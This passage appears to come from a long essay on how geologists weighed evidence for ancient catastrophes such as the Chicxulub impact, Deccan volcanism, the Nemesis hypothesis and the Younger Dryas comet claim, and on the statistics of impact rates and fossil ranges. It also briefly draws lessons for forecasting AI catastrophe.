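| Clay collects iridium | Test two older clay layers at Gubbio | No detectable iridium |
| The iridium came from ordinary crust | Look for rises in the other 27 elements | The rises that crustal rock would cause were absent |
| The iridium came out of seawater | Measure seawater off California | At most about a twentieth of the amount needed in Denmark |

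These checks made an ordinary source on Earth look unlikely. They did not identify where in space the iridium had come from.

### A one-in-a-billion hypothesis

Some scientists already suspected that a nearby supernova, an exploding star, had caused the extinction. Alvarez and colleagues calculated that the star would have had to explode about a tenth of a light-year from the Sun to deliver so much iridium. They put the probability of a supernova that close in the last 100 million years at about one in a billion, but they tested the idea anyway because the tests were possible.

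The first test was a search for plutonium-244, a radioactive form of plutonium that supernovae make. Half of it decays about every 80 million years. Any that the Earth had when it formed has decayed to almost nothing, but more than half of what arrived 65 million years ago would still be there. A supernova should have produced about one atom of it for every thousand atoms of iridium. The team found none, although their method could detect less than a tenth of the expected amount. The result was not conclusive, because seawater might have separated the plutonium from the iridium.

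The other test, which did not have that weakness, compared the amounts of iridium's two stable isotopes, forms of the element with different weights. The sea can hardly separate them because their chemistry is practically the same. Throughout the solar system they occur in a ratio of about 37 to 63, but each supernova makes its own ratio, which may differ from the usual one by as much as a factor of two. The ratio in the clay differed from that of ordinary iridium by 0.03%, with an uncertainty of 0.65%, so the iridium had almost certainly come from inside the solar system.

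Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance of finding plutonium by mistake, for example through contamination. A single positive result would then have had a likelihood ratio of at most 1,000, and would have raised the probability of a supernova from one in a billion to about one in a million. Three such results, with independent sources of error, would have raised it to about even odds. Evidence can therefore overcome a prior of one in a billion, but it takes several tests that could not all go wrong for the same reason.

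### An asteroid without a crater

An asteroid impact was much more likely to begin with, since the team calculated that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across should hit the Earth roughly every 100 million years. They proposed that the impact had thrown enough pulverised rock into the upper atmosphere to block the Sun for several years. Plants and plankton would have stopped growing, and the animals that depended on them would have starved.

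The team estimated the asteroid's size from the iridium at Gubbio. They multiplied the amount per square centimetre by the surface area of the Earth and divided by the share of iridium in a typical primitive meteorite, which gave a mass of 74 billion tonnes. Only part of the debris would have spread around the world. The team assumed 22%, a figure from the 1883 eruption of the volcano Krakatoa, which implied an asteroid 6.6 kilometres wide. The thickness of the clay gave 7.5 kilometres, and the larger amount of iridium in Denmark gave 14. They settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4. The agreement between the estimates is less impressive than it seems, because several of them use the same Krakatoa figure, which the team warned could be seriously wrong.

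Their hypothesis predicted that the clay, as fallout, would differ in composition from the clay mixed into the limestone above and below it, and it did. It also predicted that dinosaurs and plankton had died out together, but fossils and magnetic measurements from New Mexico seemed to show that the dinosaurs had lasted longer. Finally, it predicted a crater about 200 kilometres wide. Geologists knew of only three craters even half that size, and two were far too old and the other was probably too young.

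Like Bretz in 1927, Alvarez and colleagues in 1980 had good traces of a catastrophe but were missing an important piece, in their case the crater. They had a better excuse than Bretz, because the asteroid had about a two-thirds chance of hitting the ocean, and much of the ocean floor of that time has since sunk back into the Earth's interior. This excuse was valid, but it also meant that a failure to find the crater would have counted only weakly against them.

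### Shocked quartz and Chicxulub

Quartz grains in the boundary layer provided further evidence. They contain sets of microscopic parallel planes, which form under sudden, immense pressure and are also found in quartz from impact craters and nuclear test sites. The debris was thickest and coarsest around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, which suggested where to look for the crater. In 1991 geologists identified it beneath Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. The crater, now called Chicxulub, is 180 to 200 kilometres wide.

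*The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (Schulte, Alegret and colleagues, 2010), a review by 41 scientists, brought together evidence from more than 350 sites. The debris can be 80 metres thick or more near the crater, but is a few centimetres thick between 1,000 and 5,000 kilometres away and a few millimetres thick beyond that. Fragments in the debris match the rocks at Chicxulub in composition and age. In several places they include crystals about 545 million years old, the same age as crystals in the rock beneath the crater.

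The review also answered an objection about timing. The palaeontologist Gerta Keller and her colleagues argued that Chicxulub formed about 300,000 years before the extinction, too early to have caused it. They pointed to sediment between the impact debris and the extinction level in Mexico and inside the crater, and to an older clay in Texas that they took for the original fallout. Schulte and colleagues replied that the Texas clay contains no impact debris and looks like volcanic ash. They argued that giant waves and collapsing slopes deposited the Mexican sediments within a very short time. If those sediments had built up slowly, the shallow-water fossils in them would mean that sea level had risen and fallen by more than 500 metres. Deep-sea records also show no gap of 300,000 years and no sign of another large impact.

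This was a reasonable dispute about dates, and someone who accepted the impact could take either side. The review's answer is convincing because it doesn't depend on any single site.

### The case for the volcanoes

Another possible cause of the extinction was a series of enormous eruptions in India, which left lava kilometres thick in a region called the Deccan Traps. Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs' death* describes this extinction as the only one known to coincide with both a giant impact and a giant eruption. *Using Quantitative Paleosecular Variation Analysis to Refine the Tempo of Deccan Eruptions* notes that eruptions on this scale have accompanied several other mass extinctions. A geologist who went only by the base rate would therefore have concluded that the eruptions caused this one.

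The evidence specific to this extinction favours the impact. Schulte and colleagues estimate that the asteroid released 100 to 500 billion tonnes of sulfur within minutes, while the Deccan eruptions released 0.05 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the eruptions would have taken 200 to 10,000 years to release as much as the asteroid did. Sulfur cools the climate by forming droplets that block sunlight, but the droplets fall out of the air within a few years, so the rate of release matters more than the total.

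Geologists still disagree about how much of the Deccan lava erupted before the extinction. Sprain, Renne and colleagues dated the flows in *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (2019) and concluded that about 75% of the lava erupted after the extinction. In the same issue of the journal, a team using a different dating method found four large pulses, with the fastest eruptions both before and after the extinction. Kale, Upasani and colleagues calculated in *Spatio-temporal volume recalibration shows Deccan volcanism caused Terminal Cretaceous Mass Extinction* (2025) that about 70% erupted before it. Despite the title, they claim in the abstract only that the gases "set the stage" for the extinction.

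Dates for the climate changes are easier to interpret. Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025), in *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases*, used chemical traces in marine sediments to link the eruptions to climate change, starting more than 400,000 years before the extinction. O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024), in *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, studied ancient peat from the western United States. They found about 3°C of long-term warming before the extinction and a volcanic cold spell about 30,000 years before it. The cold spell came far too early for the sulfur from that episode to have been the immediate cause of the extinction.

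Some of the warming may have come from buried coal heated by magma. Baumann, Adatte and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Impact of Deccan Volcanism on Organic Sediments*, estimate that this released about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, and suggest that the volcanism may have made the effects of the impact worse. But *Short- and Long-term carbon cycle and climate responses* (2025) puts the early Deccan warming at about 2°C and the cooling after the impact at 10°C or more. The volcanoes probably put some living things under strain, but it is still unknown whether the asteroid would have killed as many without them.

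### What hit the Earth

Recent work has focused on the asteroid itself. Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024), in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, measured ruthenium, another platinum-like metal, at three boundary sites and compared it with debris from other impacts. They concluded that the asteroid was a carbon-rich type that formed beyond Jupiter's orbit. Debris from five other impacts in the last 470 million years looked more like that of stony asteroids from nearer the Sun. According to Scientific American's *We Know the Origins of the Asteroid That Killed the Dinosaurs*, the ruthenium could not have come from volcanoes and probably did not come from a comet.

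Makhatadze, Moynier and colleagues (2026), in *The origin of Cretaceous-Palaeogene impactor revealed by nickel isotopes*, narrowed the asteroid's type down to CO chondrites, a rare group of meteorites, and a few unclassified meteorites. CO chondrites contain relatively little water and sulfur. Much of the gas that disturbed the climate may therefore have come from the rock the asteroid hit, according to *A new isotopic clue reveals the origin of the asteroid* (IPGP, 2026), an account from the Paris institute where Makhatadze works.

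Estimates of the sulfur from that rock are also changing. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* argues for a smaller role than earlier work did. This weakens the comparison with the Deccan eruptions, but not the evidence that the impact happened. The original idea about dust has changed too. By 2010, Schulte and colleagues thought fine rock dust alone could not have caused a catastrophic winter, and gave more weight to sulfur and soot. Alvarez and colleagues, like Bretz, had correctly identified the event even though they got some of the details wrong.

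### Why the evidence was convincing

In both cases, the later evidence was independent of the earlier evidence. Three observations that are each ten times as probable under a catastrophe as under its rival have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, but only if no single rival explanation can account for all of them. Flint's buried valleys could explain hundreds of ridge crossings as easily as one, so finding more crossings added little support for Bretz's case. The ripples in Montana were much stronger evidence because they came from another place and another geologist, and Flint's theory did not predict them. Similarly, someone who explained the iridium by unusual ocean currents would still have had to explain the shocked quartz and the crater.

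Geologists also needed a plausible cause for each catastrophe. Ice dams do burst, and astronomers can see asteroids whose paths cross the Earth's. Before anyone had connected Lake Missoula with the scablands, there was a chance that no adequate source of water had ever existed. Identifying the lake as a source removed most of that doubt and so raised the prior probability of the flood, but Bretz still needed the ripples to show that the flood had happened.

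Finally, both hypotheses led to predictions that could have failed. The valleys below the scablands might have been undisturbed, and the layer at Gubbio might have had no counterpart in Denmark. Bretz's test was especially good because he said in advance which result would count against his hypothesis.

Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe cannot offer physical traces of it, but can describe a mechanism and predict what we should see beforehand if the mechanism is real. Forecasters may also have less time than geologists, who could spend forty years on the scablands at no risk to anyone because the flood was already over.

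## What statistical reasoning supported the change?

In 1980, Alvarez and colleagues used a rate of one 10-kilometre asteroid impact every 100 million years, though nobody in recorded history has seen such an impact. Astronomers can estimate the rate without waiting for one by counting the asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's and multiplying by the average chance that each hits in a given year. In the 1980s, palaeontologists were also working out why a sudden extinction can look gradual in the fossil record.

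### The 1980 calculation

An asteroid hits the Earth only if the two orbits almost touch and both bodies reach that point at the same moment. Small errors in a measured orbit grow with time. Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023) explain in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* that after a few centuries, astronomers may have no idea where on its orbit an asteroid will be. The astronomer Ernst Öpik had earlier assumed that over very long periods an asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on its orbit, which let him calculate the chance of a collision from the geometry of the orbits. He found that a typical Earth-crossing asteroid would take about 200 million years to hit the Earth.

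Two other scientists, Eugene Shoemaker and George Wetherill, had independently estimated that about 700 of these asteroids were more than a kilometre wide. To get from there to 10 kilometres, Alvarez and colleagues needed a magnitude-frequency relation, the rule by which events become rarer as they become larger. The number of asteroids falls roughly with the square of the diameter:

number wider than d kilometres ≈ 700 / d².

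There should therefore be about seven objects wider than 10 kilometres. If each takes 200 million years on average to hit the Earth, one of the seven should hit roughly every 30 million years (200 million / 7).

The team instead used Shoemaker's more sophisticated calculation, which gave 100 million years. The difference shows how sensitive the method is to the exponent. If the number of asteroids fell with the 2.5 power of the diameter rather than the square, there would be about two wider than 10 kilometres and one impact every 90 million years. Alvarez and colleagues stated their assumption that the rule for 1-kilometre asteroids also held at 10 kilometres. A threefold error mattered little to their argument, because animals have left abundant fossils for about 570 million years and either rate implies several large impacts in that time.

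Their reasoning was weaker when they used the impact rate as one of their four estimates of the asteroid's size. They wanted impacts to explain the earlier mass extinctions too, which had occurred roughly every 100 million years, so they chose the size of asteroid that arrives about that often. The resulting estimate of 10 kilometres therefore depended partly on their hypothesis.

Later work has supported the main inputs to the calculation. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues cite an estimate of 962 near-Earth objects about a kilometre wide or more, including some whose orbits do not cross the Earth's. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues simulated five million near-Earth objects for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. That is a chance of four in a billion per object per year, close to the five in a billion implied by Öpik's 200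 million years, though with only three hits the agreement may be partly luck.

Nugent and colleagues also compared estimates since 1941 of how often something wider than about 140 metres hits the Earth. They describe the early and recent figures as broadly similar, which somewhat overstates the agreement, since the estimates range from once in 2,000 years to once in 100,000. But Öpik's 1958 estimate of once in about 22,000 years is close to the once in 25,000 from two of the most detailed recent studies. Since these estimates stayed close while astronomers discovered thousands of asteroids, the undiscovered ones probably resemble those already found. Nugent and colleagues allow for one possible exception, objects from outside the solar system, of which they knew only two.

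### What craters add

Telescopes show only the asteroids that exist now. If there are unusually many, the calculation will overestimate the past rate. Craters provide a check because they have accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. Geologists can count the craters above a certain size on a stretch of old, stable rock, divide by its area and age, and scale the result up to the whole planet.

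According to Alvarez and colleagues, both kinds of evidence showed a nearly constant bombardment over the last billion years. They sent their analysis to Richard Grieve, a crater specialist, who found nothing in it "at odds with your premise". They then cut most of the details from the published paper.

The agreement matters because the two methods have different sources of error. A crowded sky would skew the astronomers' count of asteroids but not the geologists' count of craters, which is instead reduced by erosion. The crater count is also incomplete because most of the Earth is ocean, where craters are hard to find and the floor is young. And if an impact had prevented humans from evolving, nobody would be here to count its crater.

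### Five thousand quiet years

At a return period of 100 million years, the probability that 5,000 years of written history contain no such impact is

exp(−5,000 / 100,000,000) ≈ 0.99995.

Someone who thought these impacts never happened would have put the probability of a historical record without one at exactly 1. The likelihood ratio between the two views is 1.00005, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer either. Even the 300,000 years of the human species have a 99.7% chance of containing no impact of this size, compared with about 0.3% for the 570 million years of abundant fossils.

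By 1980, a geologist who accepted the astronomers' impact rate should have been almost certain that an asteroid of this size had hit the Earth since animals became common. The open questions were when it hit and whether it had killed anything.

The palaeontologist David Raup used the impact rate to ask how likely it was that a large impact and the extinction of the dinosaurs had happened at about the same time by chance. The estimate was twelve 10-kilometre impacts in the 570 million years since fossils became abundant. Suppose geologists can date both events only to within half a million years of each other, a window a million years wide. The chance that at least one of twelve randomly timed impacts falls in that window is about 12 in 570, or 2%. If they can narrow the window to 100,000 years, the chance drops to 0.2%. This is why the dispute about whether the Chicxulub impact came 300,000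 years before the extinction mattered so much.

### Why sudden extinctions look gradual

Charles Darwin did not believe in mass extinctions. In *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, Raup (1995) quotes him attributing the sudden disappearance of the ammonites, extinct coiled-shell relatives of squid, to long intervals of time missing between rock formations. The ammonites could have died out slowly during such an interval without leaving a trace. Darwin's reasoning was sound, since missing time had also made the break above the English coal beds look abrupt.

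In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps described how a sudden extinction can look gradual in the fossil record, which is now called the Signor-Lipps effect. Palaeontologists almost never find the last member of a species. The highest fossil of a common species may lie just below the level where it died out, but the highest fossil of a rare species may lie many metres lower. Even if an asteroid killed every species on the same day, their last known fossils would be at different heights, as if the species had disappeared one by one.

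This does not show that any particular extinction was sudden. *K/T, Sig-Lipps (or is it Signor-Lip?)*, a message on a palaeontologists' mailing list, stresses that Signor and Lipps concluded only that first and last fossils alone cannot settle whether an extinction was abrupt or gradual. Staggered last fossils are about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and they are weak evidence for either.

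Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates for Ends of Local Taxon*, worked out how far above its highest fossil a species might have survived. If fossils turn up at n levels, scattered at random through the rocks that formed while the species lived there, the upper limit at confidence C is the observed range multiplied by

a = (1 − C)^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1.

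For ten finds over 100 metres of rock at 95% confidence, a is 0.05^(−1/9) − 1, or about 0.39, so the species could have survived for up to another 39 metres of rock.

Gingerich and Uhen's *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges* gives a simple way to see why. One of the ten finds marks the bottom of the range, which leaves nine. If the true range was 139 metres, each of the nine had a 100/139, or 72%, chance of falling within the observed 100 metres. The chance that all nine did is 0.72 to the ninth power, or about 5%. A longer true range would make such a compact group of finds even less likely.

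The uncertainty shrinks quickly as fossils accumulate, and with only two or three it is enormous:

| Levels with fossils | Possible survival above the highest fossil, for an observed range of 100 m (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,900 m |
| 3 | 347 m |
| 6 | 82 m |
| 10 | 39 m |
| 20 | 17 m |
| 50 | 6 m |

### The ammonites of Seymour Island

Strauss and Sadler tried the formula on ammonites from Seymour Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula. The rock there is thick, uniform, fine sediment, and because the ground was frozen, Carlos Macellari could collect only the fossils that lay on the surface. Both facts made it more reasonable to treat the finds as random.

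Strauss and Sadler accepted that two of the ammonites might "just barely" have died out together, although their highest fossils are 56 metres apart. The one that disappears first had left fossils at eight levels over 112 metres, so it could have survived through another 60 metres of rock, just enough to reach the highest fossil of the other. The other could also have lasted longer. When Sadler later mapped the same rocks more closely, he found ammonites above their previously recorded limits, as expected from the method. Palaeontologists disagreed about what the very highest ones meant.

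Failing to rule out a simultaneous extinction does not show that there was one, especially with so few fossils. *Confidence intervals for the duration of a mass extinction* proposes that palaeontologists estimate the range of durations that fit the evidence, instead of asking whether an extinction was sudden or gradual. This is a better approach because a species that died out in a week can leave the same fossils as one that died out over 10,000 years.

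The formula can also give false confidence. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warns that if fossils become scarcer towards the end of a range, the true end will lie outside the calculated interval much more often than 5% of the time. A species in slow decline would leave this pattern of fossils.

Tobin (2017), in *Recognition of a likely two phased extinction at the K-Pg boundary*, reanalysed the Seymour Island collections with a related method. Macellari's ammonites fitted a single sudden extinction at the boundary, as most earlier studies had found. But almost every collection that included sea-floor molluscs showed an additional group of disappearances about 45 metres below the boundary, some 140,000 to 290,000 years before it. Witts (2016), in *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction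 in Antarctica*, had used some of the same fossils to argue for a single rapid extinction. Tobin could not rule out that a change in the sediment produced the earlier group, but the result suggests that correcting for missing fossils does not make every drawn-out extinction look sudden.

### Rates depend on how long one measures

In 1981, Sadler described a separate problem, now called the Sadler effect. Sediment usually appears to build up more slowly when geologists measure the rate over a longer span of time.

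Suppose a river floods once a century and drops 10 centimetres of mud in a day. Over that day, mud accumulates at a rate of about 36 metres a year. Over a century, the rate is 1 millimetre a year. If erosion later removes nine of every ten layers, the rate over 10,000 years is 0.1 millimetres a year. All three figures are correct, but a geologist who compared the first with the last would wrongly conclude that the river had become 360,000 times more active.

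A long-run average also doesn't show how the change occurred. If one divides the thickness of a bed by the 10,000 years it took to form, it seems to have formed gently and steadily, even if all of it arrived in ten days. When Lyell inferred slow change from thick rocks and plenty of time, he could have been right about the average rate but wrong about the rate on nearly every day when sediment arrived. When change comes in bursts, most short periods are calmer than average, so someone who watched the river for a randomly chosen year would probably see no mud arrive.

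### The kill curve

Extinctions also come in bursts. In *A kill curve for Phanerozoic marine species*, Raup used the recorded lifespans of 17,621 genera, or groups of related species, to estimate how often extinctions of different sizes occur. A species' average risk of extinction was 0.25 per million years, or an average lifespan of about four million years. But this average combined long periods of almost no extinction with occasional pulses of many extinctions.

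Raup's kill curve has the same form as the graphs engineers use for floods. It gives the return period for a short episode that kills at least a given share of all species. The last two columns below apply the constant-hazard formula to his figures.

| Share of species killed | Return period | Chance of none in 5,000 years | Chance of none in 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million years | 99.5% | 74% |
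| 30% | 10 million years | 99.95% | 97% |
| 65% | 100 million years | 99.995% | 99.7% |

It would therefore not have been surprising if humans had never lived through an episode from any row of this table.

The curve also shows that species do not die out independently. Among 1,000 species with the average risk, we would expect to lose two or three in 10,000 years. The chance of losing 100 by coincidence is so small that we would not expect it to happen in the lifetime of the universe, yet Raup's curve has episodes of that size every million years. This is a strong argument that common causes killed many species at once, even if we can't identify those causes.

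In the 1995 paper, Raup found no gap between mass extinctions and ordinary ones. He compared the line between them to the arbitrary wind speed that separates hurricanes from slightly weaker storms. The five largest extinctions killed only about 4% of the species that died out over 600 million years. We could therefore almost ignore catastrophes when explaining how most species end, but we would need to include them when estimating the chance of losing most species at once.

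The figures are less exact than they look in the table. Most species never left a fossil, and those that did tended to be widespread and long-lived, so Raup thought four million years was probably too high. He also had to infer species losses from losses of genera. The chances in the table assume a constant hazard, which the curve alone does not establish.

The curve also doesn't show what caused the extinctions. In *Cumulative Frequency Distribution of Past Species Extinctions*, Raup matched it with the known rate of impacts to explore what he called the "possibly absurd proposition" that impacts caused most of them. The match implied that impacts leaving craters under 30 kilometres wide cause negligible extinction, and that those leaving craters of 100 to 150 kilometres kill 45% to 60% of species. These figures are reasonable, but any impact rate that resembled the extinction rate would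 have produced them. Huge volcanic eruptions accompanied several of the same extinctions, so the proposition now looks doubtful, but the kill curve doesn't depend on it.

### How surveys lowered the risk

The statistical arguments so far mostly raise the estimated probability of catastrophe above what a quiet record would suggest. But a better understanding of how a catastrophe would happen can also lower an estimate.

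In 1998 the United States Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide. By February 2023 the catalogue was about 95% complete, according to Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues, and none of the objects in it threatens the Earth in the next 100 years. Before the surveys, one could reasonably have multiplied 962 objects by Öpik's annual chance of 1 in 200 million per object, which gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an impact per century. If only the undiscovered 5% could still hit the Earth, the chance for the coming century is nearer 1 in 40,000. This leaves out comets on very long orbits, which nobody can list in advance. For objects wider than 140 metres, Nugent and colleagues estimate that discoveries remove between 38% and 55% of the risk.

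Unless someone deflects them, asteroids will hit the Earth as often over the next hundred million years as they did before, because there are just as many of them. Astronomers used to average over all the positions the asteroids might occupy, but now they know where the asteroids are. That knowledge eventually stops being useful for predicting impacts, because close passes by planets spread out the paths an asteroid might take. This takes tens of thousands of years for some asteroids, but only decades for one called Apophis.

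The asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered in December 2024, shows how the estimates change for a single object. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) lists the estimated chances of an impact in December 2032. They rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, and further observations reduced it to 0.28% and then to 0.004%.

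*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (European Space Agency, 2025) describes the rise and fall in the estimated risk as a well-understood pattern, though it may have looked to someone following the news as if experts had retracted an alarm. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1,000 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on that line. The chance of a hit is 0.1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. If the estimates are sound, about 97 in 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss, so this miss is no evidence that 3% was too high.

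The same thing happened with the Moon. NASA's estimate of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit it rose from 0.8% to 4.3%. NASA then ruled out an impact using observations made with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026.

Such alarms will probably become more common, because ESA expects new telescopes to detect many asteroids of this size that would previously have passed unnoticed. In Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat*, the planetary scientist Richard Binzel points out that objects this large pass harmlessly near the Earth and Moon as often as a few times a year. An increase in warnings would therefore reflect better telescopes rather than more asteroids, and a rising count of AI incidents can mislead in the same way.

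### When not to extend the curve

Extending a magnitude-frequency relation to larger events is reasonable when the same process produces small and large events and the larger sizes are not far beyond those observed. Asteroids of 1 and 10 kilometres orbit the Sun under the same laws and come largely from the same places. Even so, a slightly different exponent changed the return period threefold when the relation was extended to asteroids ten times as wide. For asteroids 100 times as wide, the same change in exponent would make a tenfold difference.

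A single power law may also fail to describe the sizes of the objects that astronomers can see. *NEOMOD* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population, uses flexible curves instead. For the smallest objects, it gives a flatter slope and a lower total than an earlier estimate. A single power law fitted to the middle of the data would not have shown this difference.

Harm need not grow in proportion to size. An asteroid 200 metres wide can destroy a region and leave the rest of the world untouched, while a much larger one may darken the sky worldwide and stop crops from growing. We can learn little from a count of local disasters about the size at which global effects begin. Nugent and colleagues warn against averaging small and large impacts together, because the many small ones would hide the few that threaten everyone.

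The most serious error is to extend a curve to events with a different cause. An engineer could plot the past century of floods on the Columbia River, which came from rain and melting snow, and use the curve to choose the height of a levee. Extended far enough, the same curve would give an absurdly long return period for the floods that cut the scablands. Bursting ice dams caused those floods, and the engineer can't estimate how often ice dams burst from any amount of data on rain and snowmelt. Anyone who wants to extrapolate from small AI failures to an AI catastrophe, or from the mildness of those failures to safety, has to show that the large event would come from the same process as the small ones.

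## Which claims of ancient catastrophe failed, and why?

Geologists have rightly rejected many claims of ancient catastrophe. These cases are less famous than the scabland flood and the Chicxulub impact because people like to retell stories about outsiders whom the experts wrongly dismissed. Someone who knows only those stories will conclude that doubters of catastrophe are usually proved wrong.

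Suppose geologists reject 100 claims of ancient catastrophe and five turn out to be true. If textbooks describe the five and omit the other 95, readers can't tell how often the geologists were right. An early dismissal also doesn't make a claim more likely to be true unless experts dismiss true claims more often than false ones. If they at first dismiss 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones, for example, a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or about 0.67, and makes a claim slightly less probable.

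Élie de Beaumont's claim that mountains rose suddenly and Dana's claim of a Connecticut flood are two early failures. Three more recent claims appeared in scientific journals and attracted a lot of attention.

### An extinction every 26 million years

Raup and Sepkoski (1984), in *Periodicity of extinctions in the geologic past*, claimed that marine extinctions had peaked about every 26 million years. Both were paleontologists. Raup later drew the kill curve, and Jack Sepkoski had compiled the dates when some 3,500 families of marine animals appeared and disappeared.

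They kept 567 extinct families with reliable dates and calculated the share that died out in each of 39 stages, the named intervals geologists use to divide the last 250 million years. They counted a stage as an extinction event if its share was higher than in the stages just before and after it, which gave 12 events.

1. Choose a cycle length, mark out evenly spaced dates, and slide them along until they fit the 12 events as closely as possible.
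2. Measure how far each event is from the nearest date.
3. Shuffle the extinction figures at random, find the new peaks, and see how often they fit the cycle as well as the real ones do.

The real events fitted a 26-million-year cycle better than those in any of the 500 shuffles or in 8,000 more. Raup and Sepkoski had tried 49 cycle lengths, and if each trial independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 39%. They corrected for this, and the result was still significant. But when they used a rival set of dates for the same stages, they found the cycle only "corroborative but not significant".

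Raup and Sepkoski also defined an event loosely, as any peak in extinction. A list of 39 random numbers has 12 or 13 peaks on average, so some of their 12 events may have been noise. They suspected that one was spurious and that three others might not stand out from ordinary extinction.

In 1987 Stigler and Wagner kept the dates of the stages but replaced the extinction figures with random ones, and the 26-million-year signal appeared again (Toulis and Bean, 2021, *Randomization Inference of Periodicity in Unequally Spaced Time Series*). The uneven lengths of the stages can produce an apparent cycle on their own. According to *A Pacemaker with P=2.48 hour Modulated the Generator of Flares* (2016), an astronomy paper on a similar problem, Stigler and Wagner agreed that the shuffling test had ruled out the kind of chance it tested for, but denied that a cycle was the only remaining explanation.

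The cycle still has defenders. In *Nemesis Reconsidered* (2010), Melott and Bambach used newer data and dates covering about 500 million years and found a 27-million-year cycle. They used one of 19 mass extinctions to set the starting point, and nine of the other 18 fell within three million years of the predicted dates. About four would be expected to do so by chance, and nine or more would do so only about 1% of the time. They also found the signal in the part of the record that Raup and Sepkoski had not used, which is better evidence than reanalysing the same data. But *Analysis of periodicity of extinction using the 2012 geological time scale* (2013), which also defends the cycle, acknowledges that the interval lengths in the 2004 time scale had a leftover 27-million-year pattern of their own. The cycle is therefore unconfirmed, and nobody has found a convincing cause for it.

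### Nemesis and the craters

The most famous proposed cause was Nemesis, a dim companion star of the Sun. In 1984 two teams suggested that it returned every 26 million years and disturbed the distant cloud of comets around the solar system, sending some of them towards the Earth. Kepler's third law gives the size of its orbit. For anything circling the Sun, the average distance in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) is the period in years raised to the power 2/3:

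26,000,000^(2/3) ≈ 88,000.

*TeV scale gravity, mirror universe, and ... dinosaurs* puts that distance at about 1.4 light-years. A star that far out is only loosely bound to the Sun, so passing stars and the pull of the Galaxy would keep changing its orbit. Melott and Bambach expected its orbital period to drift by 15% to 30% over 500 million years, but the fossil cycle they found varied by less than 10%. So even if the cycle is real, it is too regular for Nemesis to have caused it.

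Astronomers also looked for the star. Luhman (2013), in *A Search for a Distant Companion to the Sun*, searched infrared images of the sky for an object that shifted position as the Earth moved around the Sun, and found nothing. The search could have detected a planet like Jupiter at 82,000 astronomical units. Even a dim star is far brighter than Jupiter, so it should have been visible well beyond that distance.

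If comet showers had hit the Earth at regular intervals, the ages of craters should show the pattern. Several teams reported one, but their periods ranged from 13 to 50 million years. Bailer-Jones (2011), in *Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering*, explained how such results arise. The ages of 18 craters wider than 35 kilometres are 6.5 times as likely under a 34-million-year cycle as under a constant rate of impacts. But nobody had predicted 34 million years beforehand, so the fair comparison averages over every period that someone might have proposed, including the many that fit badly. For periods from 10 to 50 million years, the likelihood ratio is then 0.71, which slightly favours the constant rate.

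Many of the earlier studies had also compared a cycle of impacts only with a constant rate. Bailer-Jones added a third possibility, that the known craters become rarer with age, as they would if erosion destroyed the old ones. For 42 craters over five kilometres wide, the evidence favoured this decline with age over a cycle by about 1,500 to 1.

Rampino had cited periodic catastrophes against Lyell. In 2015 he and a colleague again reported a cycle of about 26 million years, this time in the ages of 37 craters. Meier and Holm-Alwmark (2017) checked those ages in *A tale of clusters*. One crater dated to 115 million years ago had since been redated to 485 million, and the dates of others had shifted by 12 and 27 million years. With corrected ages, the signal fell just below the threshold for significance, and it disappeared among the 14 best-dated craters. A weak cycle could still go undetected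 in so few craters, but Meier and Holm-Alwmark calculated that they would probably have detected one that accounted for more than 80% of the impacts.

### The Younger Dryas

About 12,900 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, the Northern Hemisphere suddenly became cold again and stayed cold for more than a thousand years. The usual explanation for this cold period, called the Younger Dryas, is that meltwater poured into the North Atlantic and slowed the currents that carry warm water north. In 2007 a group of scientists proposed that pieces of a comet had hit the Earth or exploded in the air, and that this had started the cooling, helped to kill mammoths and other large animals, and disrupted the Clovis people of North America.

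Both sides accept that the cooling was abrupt. The main rival explanations, meltwater floods and volcanic eruptions, are also sudden events, so rejecting the comet explanation does not support the view that change is slow and steady.

In a long 2023 review, *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*, Holliday and 12 colleagues argued that supporters had never settled on one consistent account of what happened, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Bretz, by contrast, had said exactly where his flood must have left traces. The review also cited observations that other scientists could not reproduce, and found no support for a catastrophic decline in human populations.

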